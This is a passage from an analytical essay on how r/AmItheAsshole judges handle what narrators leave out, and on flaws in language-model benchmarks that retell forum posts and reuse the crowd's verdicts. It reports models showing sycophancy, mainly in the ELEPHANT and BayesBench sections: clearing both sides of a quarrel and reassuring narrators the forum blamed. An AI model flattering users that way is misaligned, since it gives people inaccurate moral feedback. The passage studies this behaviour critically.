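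For provocation, *h* and *w* stay the same but *s* is lower. Someone whose sister insulted them without cause would usually say so, because it is their best defense. If *s* is only 20%, the answer rises to 50%. The dinner narrator never says that the remark was unprovoked, and a careful judge might hold that omission against them but infer nothing from the missing arrival time.

This suggests that judges can detect some omissions much more easily than others. If the narrator leaves out a provocation, the sister's behaviour is hard to explain, and readers can notice the gap. But a narrator who leaves out the consequences of their own act, as the perpetrators in Stillwell and Baumeister's studies tended to, may leave no visible gap. If the sister spent the rest of her birthday crying in the bathroom, for example, the post reads just as smoothly without that detail.

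A direct question can restore the conditions for unravelling. Once a commenter has asked when the narrator arrived, readers can no longer explain the narrator's silence by saying the subject never came up, and they can infer a good deal if the narrator answers every other comment. A narrator who answers nothing may simply have logged off. Judges also rarely ask, as the forum's small share of INFO votes indicates.

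### What people infer in experiments

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument in a game much like the five-number example. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or withheld it. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

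Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers withheld from them. Jin and colleagues also asked receivers what they believed about these numbers, and their guesses were strongly related to those beliefs. This rules out the explanation that receivers suspected the worst but hesitated to act on it. Many receivers' beliefs were too favourable when they had no repeated feedback on how their guesses compared with the truth.

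These receivers knew that the sender had the number and couldn't lie about it. They also knew exactly which fact was missing, and they had money at stake. Forum judges lack these advantages. If many people still underestimate what silence means under those conditions, forum judges are unlikely to do much better with a family quarrel.

The economist Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) suggests why they fall short. Enke had people estimate an average from a selective sample of numbers. A substantial fraction just averaged the numbers they saw, and for many, the missing numbers apparently never came to mind. People made this mistake more often when the calculation was more complex. The mock jurors seem to have overlooked the absent side in a similar way.

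People outside the laboratory also miss some fairly conspicuous omissions. Film distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, presumably because they expect bad reviews. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more box office revenue in the United States, and with signs of disappointment among the people who saw it. Films weren't withheld at random, so something else about them could explain part of the difference. But we would expect disappointed audiences if some filmgoers hadn't taken the missing reviews as a warning.

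Forcing people to disclose everything doesn't necessarily help. In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report the truth but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. A forum narrator can do something similar by mentioning the two hours halfway through a long paragraph about parking. A judge who goes by the stated facts should count that detail, but many judges may miss it.

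### What forum judges can learn from experience

Readers do infer what a narrator has left out, but many infer too little, even when the inference is easy. As with the mock jurors, this doesn't refute the reconstruction reading, because a judge can try to work out what happened and still overlook a missing fact. Such errors will usually favour the narrator.

Researchers could measure how often forum readers make that mistake by presenting retellings as forum posts, using ones whose source story is known, like those from Stillwell and Baumeister's experiments. Readers would vote and list what they think is missing. Comparing those lists with the source would show which omissions readers caught and which they imagined. Some readers should only vote, because asking for a list would itself prompt suspicion.

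Regular judges may have become good at this through practice. Somebody who has read a thousand posts may recognise the kind of story that later turns out to be misleading. But practice helped in the disclosure game because receivers repeatedly found out the hidden number, and a forum judge almost never finds out what happened. Only some narrators post updates, and those are still the narrator's own account.

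A column on disclosure at VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, recommends helping customers to understand "the sound of silence". The forum's judges instead learn, quickly and in public, how other judges voted and which comment ranked first. A judge who correctly suspects the missing two hours gets downvoted if everyone else in the thread believes the narrator. With practice, that judge might become very good at predicting the crowd's verdict without getting any better at working out when the narrator arrived.

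## Whether judges respond to the narrator's character

Judges who can't tell what the narrator of the dinner post left out can still form an impression of the narrator. The forum's name is a question about a person rather than an act, and if judges answer it literally, the character reading is correct. But judges can also use their impression of the narrator to guess at the missing facts, and their votes would then fit the reconstruction reading.

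### When opinions of the act and the person diverge

In "A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment" (2015), Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argue that people making moral judgments often assess the person rather than the act. People want to know what others are like, so they give extra weight to whatever in an act reveals most about character, even if the act did little harm.

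The earlier experiments in "Moral Signals, Public Outrage, and Immaterial Harms" (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011) showed that people's opinion of an act can differ from their opinion of the person who did it. Participants compared two men who had each discovered that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. Participants thought beating the woman was more blameworthy, but that beating the cat revealed a worse character. In another experiment, participants preferred to hire the more expensive of two chief executives when the cheaper one had asked for a frivolous perk.

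Forum conflicts are non-violent and often involve little harm, so character could matter a lot there. Suppose the dinner narrator had taken back the birthday present, a cheap candle, on the way out. The sister would lose almost nothing, but many judges would think worse of the narrator. The experimenters could ask about the act and the person separately, but a forum judge has only one vote to cover both.

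In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) had a language model rate 126,716 forum comments for warmth and understanding towards the narrator. YTA comments generally contained less of both, but some judges who voted YTA were still sympathetic. In one example, a judge votes YTA on a woman in conflict with her fiancé but agrees that she shouldn't have to change her name. That vote doesn't simply reflect a lack of sympathy. However, sympathy is only a rough guide to what the judge thinks of her character, because people can feel sorry for someone they consider selfish.

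### What judges quote from a post

On Reddit, commenters can quote a sentence from a post before responding to it. In *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, Xi and Singh (2023) used these quotations to find out what draws judges' attention. They collected 24,672 posts that judges had quoted from, along with 175,988 comments. Judges had quoted about one sentence in five.

Xi and Singh matched the sentences to events in ATOMIC, a database that links everyday events to the traits people infer from them. For example, people who force others to do something are seen as controlling and aggressive. Three raters checked 150 sentences and gave the matches an average score above 4 out of 5.

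Judges were more likely to quote sentences about events that suggest bad traits. For example, they were more likely to quote a sentence about a threat, which ATOMIC links to being immature and frightening, and less likely to quote one about a decision to go to college. For the events that judges were more likely to quote, the odds of a quotation were 1.42 to 3.33 times as high as for other events of the same general kind. Swearing had an even larger effect in some contexts, with an odds ratio of 4.19. Concrete details such as times tended to make a quotation less likely.

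The quoted events also predicted blame. Judges tended to blame people who were mean to others and to excuse people who had been bullied. Xi and Singh conclude that negative traits increase blame and traits that evoke sympathy reduce it. They cite the person-centred account in support.

That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Nobody asked the judges what traits they saw. The traits came from ATOMIC, which assigns them based on the event, so judges who cared only about conduct would produce much the same pattern. They would blame someone for making a threat, and the analysis would count that blame as a response to "frightening". To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which the same act suggests different traits in different people.

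A quotation also doesn't show whether the judge accepted it. A judge might quote "I didn't make a scene" as evidence of restraint or to dismiss it as spin.

### How blamed narrators write

Every forum narrator is both a character in the story and the person telling it. In *Author as Character and Narrator*, Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these two roles separately. They compared posts with YTA flair to posts with NTA flair, using 38,060 posts of at least 500 words. For the character, they measured things like age, gender and control over events, and for the narrator, they measured vocabulary and emotional tone.

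They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. Words such as "think", "feel" and "know" were more common in YTA posts (*d* = 0.22), as were tentative words such as "if" and "or" (0.18). NTA posts contained more words for family members (0.24) and more uses of "I" and "my" (0.17). These differences are small. If the scores followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.22 would mean a randomly chosen YTA post scored higher than a randomly chosen NTA post about 56% of the time.

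Giorgi and colleagues suggest that blamed narrators sound detached, opinionated and perhaps less truthful, though they admit that much of this is conjecture. Alternatively, narrators who did something questionable may have more to explain, and so use "I thought" and "but" more often. Their conduct would then cause both the wording and the verdict.

Of the individual words tested, "edit" had the strongest association with YTA. Narrators often add edits in response to criticism, so the word may be a result of the verdict rather than a cause of it.

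The measures of style also include a good deal of content. A post about a mother contains more family words than a post about a girlfriend, whoever writes it, and the two posts may describe different kinds of quarrel. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't clearly separate style from content. For example, they counted gender as a feature of the person in the story, but gender may also influence how someone writes.

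### Men, women and similar stories

Age and gender may offer a better test of whether judges respond to who the narrator is, because a narrator can reveal both without changing anything about the conflict. Separate studies by Botzer and colleagues and by Giorgi and colleagues found that judges more often blamed narrators who described themselves as men. According to Xi and Singh, a 2022 study by De Candia and colleagues also found harsher verdicts for men, as well as for young narrators. But Giorgi and colleagues found that older narrators fared worse.

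Men might get more blame because judges are biased against them or because men post about worse behaviour. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*. In the 33,421 posts they studied, the odds of a verdict against the narrator were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. Given the overall rate of 22%, this implies that judges found against about 31% of men and 17% of women.

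They then paired posts by men with posts by women that described similar situations. They used a language model to measure how close two posts were in meaning. A second model, trained to predict a narrator's gender from the text, helped them choose stories that either a man or a woman might plausibly have posted. They had randomly swapped gendered words during its training so that it wouldn't rely on words like "wife". The narrators in each pair also had to be within five years of each other in age, and the posts had to share a topic.

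This produced 699 pairs, in which men lost 6 percentage points more often than women. Raters who knew the forum read 100 of the pairs and considered only 63 at least somewhat similar. In those 63, the difference was 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to 16. In the other 37, it was 30 points, with an interval from 14 to 46. Poor matches therefore seem to account for much of the remaining gap. The exception was friendship and relationships, where men still did worse across the matched pairs.

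The study is good evidence that what men post about explains a large part of the difference. Its title is stronger than the evidence supports, because an interval reaching 16 points is compatible with a substantial bias. Gender is also only one thing a judge might notice about a narrator, and judges who are indifferent to it could still punish anyone who sounds selfish.

Betti and colleagues also had to assume that every post gets a similar mix of judges. Hou and colleagues studied 18,111 judges who had disclosed their age and gender in their own posts. After adjusting for features of the post and for how lenient each gender is overall, they found that judges were 3.18 percentage points more likely to vote NTA for a narrator of their own gender. Judges close to the narrator in age were also more lenient, though this effect faded among older judges.

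These findings are compatible. Women wrote 81% of the comments that Hou and colleagues analysed, so about 82% of the comments on women's posts came from women, while about 20% of those on men's posts came from men. A 3.18-point preference for one's own gender would then put men at a disadvantage of about 2 points, which is far too small to detect in 63 pairs.

The preference also depended on the other party's gender. Judges favoured a narrator of their own gender by 5.43 points when the narrator and the other party were of different genders. When both parties were of the same gender, the difference was −0.29 points, which was not statistically significant. A woman reading about another woman's quarrel with a fiancé might like the narrator more, find her easier to believe, or hold fiancés to stricter standards. Only the first explanation would clearly support the view that judges respond to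 the narrator's character.

### Signs of an unreliable narrator

Doubting a narrator often involves judging what kind of person they are. Literary scholars call a narrator unreliable when the text gives readers reason to question the account. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, asked ten people who had studied English literature to look for three kinds of unreliability in 817 short texts, including 112 posts from the forum. The study covered only narrators who mislead without meaning to.

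| Kind of unreliability | What the annotators looked for | Forum posts with it, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the narration | Hedging, defensiveness, digressions, admitted bias or poor memory | 97 |
| Between voices | Another person contradicts the narrator, or the narrator was unreliable in the past and hasn't changed | 81 |
| Resemblance to a literary type | A naïf, madman, rogue or clown | 96 |

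At least two annotators read each text, and Brei and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Across all the texts, including fiction, blog posts and hotel reviews, kappa was 0.75 for the first kind, 0.71 for the second and 0.73 for the third. Trained readers can therefore recognise these signs fairly consistently.

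The signs may reveal little about the events, even when there is agreement on them, because the forum practically requires some of them. Narrators have to explain why they might be at fault, which can count as an admission of bias, and a story about a conflict usually includes somebody who disagrees with the narrator. A sign that appears in 97 of 112 posts can't help much in telling misleading accounts from fair ones.

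The dinner post would probably qualify too. "I didn't make a scene, I just left" is defensive, and the sister's remark contradicts the narrator's view of who was selfish. Both would still be in the post if the narrator had arrived at exactly seven. Brei and colleagues also told annotators to assume that narrators were reliable unless the text suggested otherwise, and not to invent missing details. This keeps the labels consistent, but a judge trying to reconstruct the evening has to consider the missing details.

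The third kind depends most directly on the narrator's character. In one forum post, a student turns down a classmate's birthday cake and goodie bag, then stays out of the group photo. The annotators labelled this narrator a clown, meaning someone who reinterprets events, because the student treated a celebration as a matter of personal preferences. A forum judge could agree and then either condemn the student as self-centred or wonder how the refusals really sounded to the classmate.

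### Character as the thing judged, and as a clue

Readers may well judge both the story as told and the events behind it. *Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) lists ten kinds of response to stories on social media, including an opinion of the people in the story, a guess about why the author is telling it, and an explanation of why something happened. A language model wrote examples of each response for stories from many Reddit forums, and American adults rated how likely readers in those forums were to respond that way. They rated at least 78% of the examples very or somewhat likely. The ratings indicate which inferences seem natural, but not how often readers make them.

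A judge may be voting on the narrator's character, in which case new facts about what happened matter only if they change the judge's impression of the narrator. A judge may instead vote on conduct but let that impression affect what they think happened.

The formula for interpreting a narrator's silence shows how strong a clue it can be. Suppose a judge votes YTA if they think the narrator probably provoked the sister. As before, 80% of narrators who provoked the insult leave that out, and 20% of those who didn't provoke it fail to mention that it was unprovoked. The two judges below have read the same post but formed different impressions of the narrator.

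| Impression of the narrator | Chance of a provocation before considering the silence | Chance after considering it | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 10% | 31% | NTA |
| Self-absorbed | 40% | 73% | YTA |

The two judges may have the same standards for dinner guests, and they would agree if they knew what had happened. Neither is voting on whether the narrator is a good person, but someone who saw only their impressions of the narrator and their votes would conclude that the second judge had punished the narrator for being self-absorbed.

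Forum data can't easily separate these roles, because both predict that narrators who make a bad impression will get more YTA votes. The same pattern could also arise without any reaction to character, if self-absorbed people behave worse and report enough of it for even a trusting judge to blame them. The judges' written reasons help only a little. "You sound exhausting" suggests a verdict on the person and "there must be more to this" suggests a guess about the facts, but a judge can write both in the same comment.

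The experiments earlier researchers proposed would leave the same ambiguity. Giorgi and colleagues suggest changing a post's verbs to alter who seems to have power over whom, then asking new readers to vote. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025), in the journal version of their paper, describe an ideal study in which judges read the same post with the narrator's gender randomly assigned. Either experiment could show that a feature of the narrator changes votes, but not whether this happens because readers dislike the narrator or because they suspect different facts.

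### Settling the facts first

An experiment could separate the two roles by removing some readers' uncertainty about what happened. Researchers would write two versions of the dinner post with identical accounts of the evening. The narrator would mention helping a neighbour move the previous weekend in one version, and ignoring the neighbour's request for help in the other. Half the readers of each version would see only the post. The other half would also learn, from a source they trust, exactly when the narrator arrived and what everyone said.

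Let *D*₁ be the difference in YTA votes between the two versions when readers see only the post, and *D*₂ the difference when they know the facts. *D*₂ should be about zero if readers use the narrator's character only as a clue to what happened, because they already know what happened. If they judge the character itself, the difference should remain. For example, if *D*₁ were 30 percentage points and *D*₂ were 12, about 18 points would come from guesses about the evening and 12 from something else.

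Some of that remainder might not be a verdict on character. Even a complete record of the evening wouldn't show why the narrator left, and readers might assume that a considerate person left to avoid an argument and a selfish one left to spoil the party. An act's motive affects whether it is right or wrong, so readers who guess the motive from the narrator's character are still judging the act. The trusted source would have to establish the motive too, perhaps with a message the narrator sent to a friend from the taxi.

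The facts would also need to leave room for disagreement. If the facts were that the narrator had arrived on time and the sister had been cruel for no reason, almost everyone would vote NTA, and *D*₂ would be small even among readers who cared a lot about character. A narrator who arrived half an hour late and apologised would make a better test.

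## Tests that retell a story and keep the old verdict

Forum judges vote on one telling of a conflict. Several research groups have had language models reword forum posts, or retell them from the other party's side, and then asked other models who was in the wrong. To check the answers, the researchers usually reuse the verdict on the original post instead of collecting new human votes. This is safe only if the retelling didn't change anything the verdict depended on.

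Whether a reworded story should keep its old verdict depends on how we read the verdicts. Suppose someone changes "My sister humiliated me" in the dinner post to "My sister criticised me" and leaves the remark itself unchanged. On the discounting reading, a judge should vote as before, because the stated facts are the same. On the face-value reading, the narrator now has a weaker case for leaving. A judge of character might like the calmer narrator better, and a judge trying to reconstruct the evening might find the account easier to believe. Anyone who expects every verdict to stay the same after a rewording is therefore relying on the discounting reading.

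### A verdict that ignores style

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, write this expectation into a formal model. BayesBench tests how language models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives during a conversation, and one of its tasks uses posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Let *S* be the underlying situation and *F* the narrator's style of communication. The situation and the style together produce the text, but the verdict *y* depends on the situation alone:

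P(*y* | *S*, *F*) = P(*y* | *S*)

Samanta and colleagues infer that the same case should get the same verdict whatever the style.

In BayesBench's model, the verdict depends directly on the situation. Forum judges had only the narrator's text, so their votes could be independent of its style only if they filtered out the style themselves.

The situation in this model is also narrower than the events. Samanta and colleagues split each post into short segments and treat those as the evidence. For the birthday dinner, the segments would cover the sister's remark, the early exit and the family's anger, but not the two hours. A verdict that depends on these segments and not on style is *J*(facts stated in *x*), the formula for the discounting reading.

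Even under this model, a reader can't disregard style. BayesBench has a medical task with the same structure, in which a patient might report the "worst pain ever". The patient may be a hypochondriac with a minor ailment or an accurate reporter in a critical state. Style and illness are unrelated until the patient speaks, but then what a doctor infers about the illness depends on what the doctor believes about the patient's style. Similarly, "my sister screamed at me" might mean a raised voice from one narrator and actual screaming from another. A judge who wants to discount the drama has to guess how dramatic the narrator usually is, and therefore also has to guess a little about what happened.

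On the real forum, a narrator's style may also be a clue to the situation. If, for example, 30% of narrators were at fault, and 60% of those sounded defensive compared with 30% of the others, a defensive tone would raise the chance of fault from 30% to 46%. Samanta and colleagues assigned the styles themselves, so tone was not evidence of fault in their experiment. But a forum judge who had learned to be wary of defensive narrators would be reasoning sensibly, and would violate the independence assumption.

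### Three styles and one old label

Samanta and colleagues used 100 posts, each labeled with its top-voted verdict, either YTA or NTA. In the "passive" condition, the tested language model received each post one segment at a time in plain wording. In the "active" condition, a second model played the narrator and rewrote each segment as a message in a conversation, in one of three styles. The neutral style gave the facts without emotion, the conceding style added self-blame, and the defending style added grievance and justification. As the story unfolded, the researchers recorded the probability the tested model gave YTA.

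Samanta and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Much stronger models have since come out, and the researchers recommend repeating the work on frontier systems.

The models were more lenient when they talked with the simulated narrator than when they only read the same evidence. The effect was strongest early on, when the segments were mostly background. It shrank in larger models as more evidence came in, while smaller models tended to keep siding with the narrator. By the end, conversation had increased the models' error on posts the forum had judged YTA and reduced it on posts judged NTA.

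The three styles produced about the same error at every model size, but this comparison could miss an effect of style on the verdicts because it averages the error on YTA posts and NTA posts with equal weight. If *p* is the probability that a model assigns to YTA, its error is 1 − *p* on a YTA post and *p* on an NTA post. If the defending style shifted every verdict towards the narrator by lowering *p* by 10 percentage points, the error would rise by 0.10 on YTA posts and fall by 0.10 on NTA posts, and the average would stay the same.

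The models' replies did depend on the narrator's style. When a narrator conceded fault, the models pushed back against warranted self-blame in 6–20% of turns, compared with at most 5% under the other styles. The smallest Llama model told one apologetic narrator, whom the forum had judged YTA, "I don't want you to feel like you did something wrong, because you didn't." Narrators who defended themselves got more sympathy at the other party's expense.

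The labels came from judges who read the narrator's own post, in its own style, and never saw the plain segments or any of the three rewrites. Suppose the dinner post won NTA because the words "humiliated" and "completely out of line" moved the judges. A model that reads the neutral version might reasonably find the sister's remark too mild to justify walking out and answer YTA. BayesBench would count this as an error, even though the model, unlike the crowd, followed the independence assumption. The assumption is a sensible standard for a good adviser, but this experiment provides no evidence from human judges that it describes how the labels came about.

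### Eleven rewrites of each post

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare each model's verdict on a rewritten post with the same model's usual verdict on the original, rather than with the crowd's label. They therefore don't need to assume how forum judges would vote on the rewrite, but they still have to assume that each rewrite leaves the conflict unchanged, or at least that they know what it changes.

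The researchers collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then gave about 129,000 verdicts in total. All four of these models now have successors, which may be more stable or less.

Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what we would expect from chance, because the models also gave different verdicts in 4–13% of cases when they read the same unaltered post several times. Changes of viewpoint altered 24.3% of verdicts. One version kept the first person but removed the forum's own language and ended with "Am I at fault?", which changed 21.3%. The other told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which changed 27.3%.

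Van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret this as sensitivity to narrative perspective, but they concede that even a careful change of viewpoint can affect how deliberate an act seems or how close the reader feels to the people involved. Both can matter morally. Replacing "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?" also changes the question from what kind of person someone is to whether they are responsible, and a reader could sensibly answer the two differently.

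If the instructions differed between conditions, they could also account for some of the 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe them in one place as tailored to each format and in another as identical across conditions. In a separate test on 100 unaltered posts, the models changed 22.8% of their verdicts when they had to give an explanation before the verdict, and 22.5% when the same instructions were moved to the system message, the part of a prompt that sets a model's general task.

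The remaining six rewrites tried to persuade the models. They differ in whether they add spin or new facts.

| Cue | Example of the new text | What it adds | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | Spin | 11.0% |
| Self-condemnation | "I feel like I messed up here" | The narrator's doubt | 10.5% |
| Blame from others | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | Other people's opinions | 11.6% |
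| Support from others | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | Other people's opinions | 9.1% |
| Admitted habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | A fact about the narrator's past | 12.1% |
| Alleged habit | "They've done this kind of thing before" | A claim about the other party's past | 10.6% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a verdict should sometimes change when the text gains a fact. Self-justification is the most useful cue for telling whether verdicts judge the story as told or the events behind it, because it adds spin but no facts. Adding it backfired, raising the share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault by 1.9 percentage points.

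In one case, the narrator's girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator questioned her choice, and she felt judged. Most of the models blamed nobody at first. After the rewriting model replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator.

If these were human votes, the backfire would be evidence against voters simply taking the story at face value, since favourable wording should then help the narrator. It would also be evidence against voters fully discounting the wording, since it should then make no difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. People might do the same whether they were judging the narrator's character or reconstructing the events.

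However, the edit often removed something too. In the caffeine story, it cut the narrator's doubt along with the closing question. In another post, it cut "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse is a fact about the narrator, and removing it could increase blame even if the models ignored the self-justification. A cleaner test would add the self-justifying sentence and change nothing else.

Two human reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites. Both found that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed every check, including whether the text read naturally. The reviewers didn't vote on who was in the wrong, so their approval doesn't show whether forum judges would have changed their verdicts.

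### The same quarrel from the other side

A more drastic retelling tells the story from the other party's point of view. Cheng and colleagues use it to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The first version of their work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), compared models directly with the crowd. On average, eight models cleared the narrator in 42% of the posts that the forum had judged YTA. This comparison can't show whether a model disagrees with the forum because it flatters users or because it has different moral standards.

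In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) added pairs of posts to deal with this problem. They sampled 2,000 posts that the forum had judged NTA. The language model GPT-4o kept those in which the other person was clearly in the wrong, then rewrote each one from that person's perspective. This left 1,591 pairs. A tested model reads each version separately and must answer only YTA or NTA. If it answers NTA to both, Cheng, Yu and colleagues count the pair as a case of "moral sycophancy".

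This design relies less on the crowd's label. A model that blames the original narrator and clears the other party disagrees with the forum, but it has blamed only one side, so the pair doesn't count against it. The label still matters for choosing the pairs, because it helps establish that one side deserves the blame.

The 11 models they tested cleared both sides in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, later ran 1,000 of the pairs on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but in 43% on the public website. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used the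 pairs to test GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions about how agreeable to be.

Cheng and colleagues write that humans would endorse only one side of each conflict, whatever their norms. The forum's votes support this for the original post, but it is only a prediction for the rewritten version, which the forum never saw. Their human annotators checked how well GPT-4o had scored the models' replies for things like emotional validation. Klem and Peters used human annotators for the same purpose.

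### What the other party would have added

GPT-4o had only the narrator's account to work from. If it rewrote the dinner post from the sister's point of view, she might ask, "AITA for telling my sibling at my birthday dinner that they had never cared about anyone but themselves?" The rewrite would probably leave out the two hours because the original post doesn't mention them, though the real sister would have started with them.

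This can make the benchmark count the wrong answer as correct. The rewrite includes only the narrator's facts and leaves out the sister's. A model that clears the narrator and condemns the sister in the rewrite looks consistent, although anyone who knew about the two hours might have sided with her.

Rewriting can also lose facts from the original. In one post, a man is angry with his mother-in-law for screaming at his wife until she took their crying baby out of his car seat on the highway. The rewrite opens with the mother-in-law asking whether she was wrong to yell at her son-in-law after he "refused to do anything to calm his crying baby during a stressful car ride". That question leaves out the car seat, the strongest point against her.

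In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a January 2026 course project, Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though Wang still considers the remaining rate substantial. This check can't solve the dinner problem, because even a perfectly faithful rewrite omits the two hours that the narrator's post left out.

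### Is it inconsistent to clear both sides?

Klem and Peters defend the measure by arguing that siding with both users requires inconsistent moral judgments. Missing facts don't defeat this argument. If at least one of the two people was in the wrong, at least one of the NTA verdicts is mistaken about the events. Learning about the two hours might change which verdict seems mistaken, but it couldn't make both correct.

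The argument holds only if someone is in the wrong and both verdicts concern the same conduct, and neither condition is guaranteed. When nobody is at fault, a model restricted to YTA and NTA can indicate this only by answering NTA both times. GPT-4o's filter was meant to remove such cases, but it relied on the original narrator's account.

In some pairs, the two narrators also ask about different acts. In one, an aunt asks whether she was wrong not to give her niece money for graduation. In the rewrite, the niece asks whether she was wrong to feel disappointed after three weeks at her aunt's house. A reader can think that the aunt owed her no money and that the niece was not wrong to feel disappointed. A similar pair concerns a man who stopped sharing his location with his girlfriend and a woman who asked her boyfriend to keep sharing his, and it may be acceptable both to ask and to refuse.

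The rewriting instructions can also make a verdict ambiguous, because they had GPT-4o turn "Am I the asshole?" into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" An answer of NTA to a rewrite in that form could mean that the person described, who is the original narrator, did nothing wrong, which would agree with the model's first verdict. Most of the rewrites that Cheng and colleagues print ask "AITA" on the new narrator's behalf, so the problem may be uncommon, but even a few percent of pairs would affect the score.

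How serious the inconsistency is depends on what the verdicts are about. On the face-value reading, they concern two different stories, so both can be right. On the discounting reading, they should be compatible if the rewrite kept the facts and asked about the same conduct. On the reconstruction reading, both verdicts are guesses about the same events, so a judge can be reasonable each time and still be wrong once. Someone who reads only the narrator's post might think there is a 30% chance that the narrator was at fault. If they had read only the sister's post, they might have thought there was a 30% chance that the sister was at fault. These estimates don't contradict each other, because they rest on different evidence.

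They do become suspicious when they recur. If at least one person in every pair is at fault, the chances of fault that a well-calibrated judge assigns to the two narrators must average at least 50% over many pairs. A judge who keeps saying 30% is failing to allow for the missing side, as Brenner and colleagues' mock jurors did. (A model might have picked up the 30% from the real forum, where most narrators win, but half the narrators in this benchmark are people who never posted.)

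So a model can clear both sides because its training rewarded agreeing with the user, or because it treats a one-sided story as true. Cheng and colleagues ran a test that helps to separate these explanations. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer obviously a party to the quarrel. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rate for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model went from 67% to 68%. If flattery were the whole explanation, we would expect a bigger drop. The test isn't decisive, because some models kept replying to "you" in other third-person prompts, as though the user were still the main character.

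### Why one group kept the narrator

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, considered switching viewpoints but decided against it. They were studying how language models with assigned personalities argue about 131 conflicts from Scruples. Many of the other parties in these stories have no stated thoughts or feelings, so a rewrite would have had to invent some, which could introduce bias. They also point out that the narrator's reflections are often central to the moral judgment, so changing the viewpoint might distort the scenario instead of testing whether a model is consistent.

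Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o condense each story to about 200 words in the first person, but kept the old human votes as their reference. They had chosen conflicts in which equal numbers of people blamed the story's author and the others involved. They treat this even split as a score of 3 on a scale from 1 (blame the author) to 5 (blame the others). Three of their four models scored below 3, and they conclude that these models are biased towards blaming the author.

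That conclusion holds only if human judges would still split evenly on the short versions. Condensing a story can easily remove the explanations that had persuaded half the voters. If it did, people might also have blamed the author more, and no special bias would be needed to explain a score such as the 2.86 that GPT-4o gave without an assigned personality.

Liu and colleagues also tested viewpoint without changing the story, by telling a model to imagine being either the narrator or the narrator's opponent before giving it the text.

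| Viewpoint | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

When assigned a role, each model shifted blame towards the other side. No facts could have gone missing, so the role caused the shift. The test avoids the main weakness of flipped posts, but it measures something different, because forum judges aren't asked to imagine being anyone in the story. Liu and colleagues note that they had no human data for a direct comparison.

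### Giving the retellings to people

In all of these studies, language models gave the verdicts on the retold stories, so the results show how those models respond to style and viewpoint but leave open how the crowd reads a story. A model may have picked up some of the forum's habits from its training data, but later training to be helpful or polite could have changed them. The closest human evidence concerns responses other than verdicts, such as Krems and colleagues' finding that listeners warmed more to a hurt speaker than to an angry one.

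Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show some people the original post and others the same post with one added sentence of self-justification, then compare the votes to see whether the sentence backfires with people too.

If 30% of people blame the original narrator, such a study would need about 9,300 independent votes on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 1.9 points, the size of the effect in the models. Detecting a rise of ten points would take only about 350 votes per version. A null result from a few hundred people would therefore not rule out an effect as small as the one in the models.

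To test the other party's side properly, researchers would need two real accounts of the same quarrel. They could recruit pairs of siblings, flatmates or partners and have each person write a post without seeing the other's. The sister could then mention the two hours herself. One group of judges would vote after reading the narrator's post, and another after reading the sister's.

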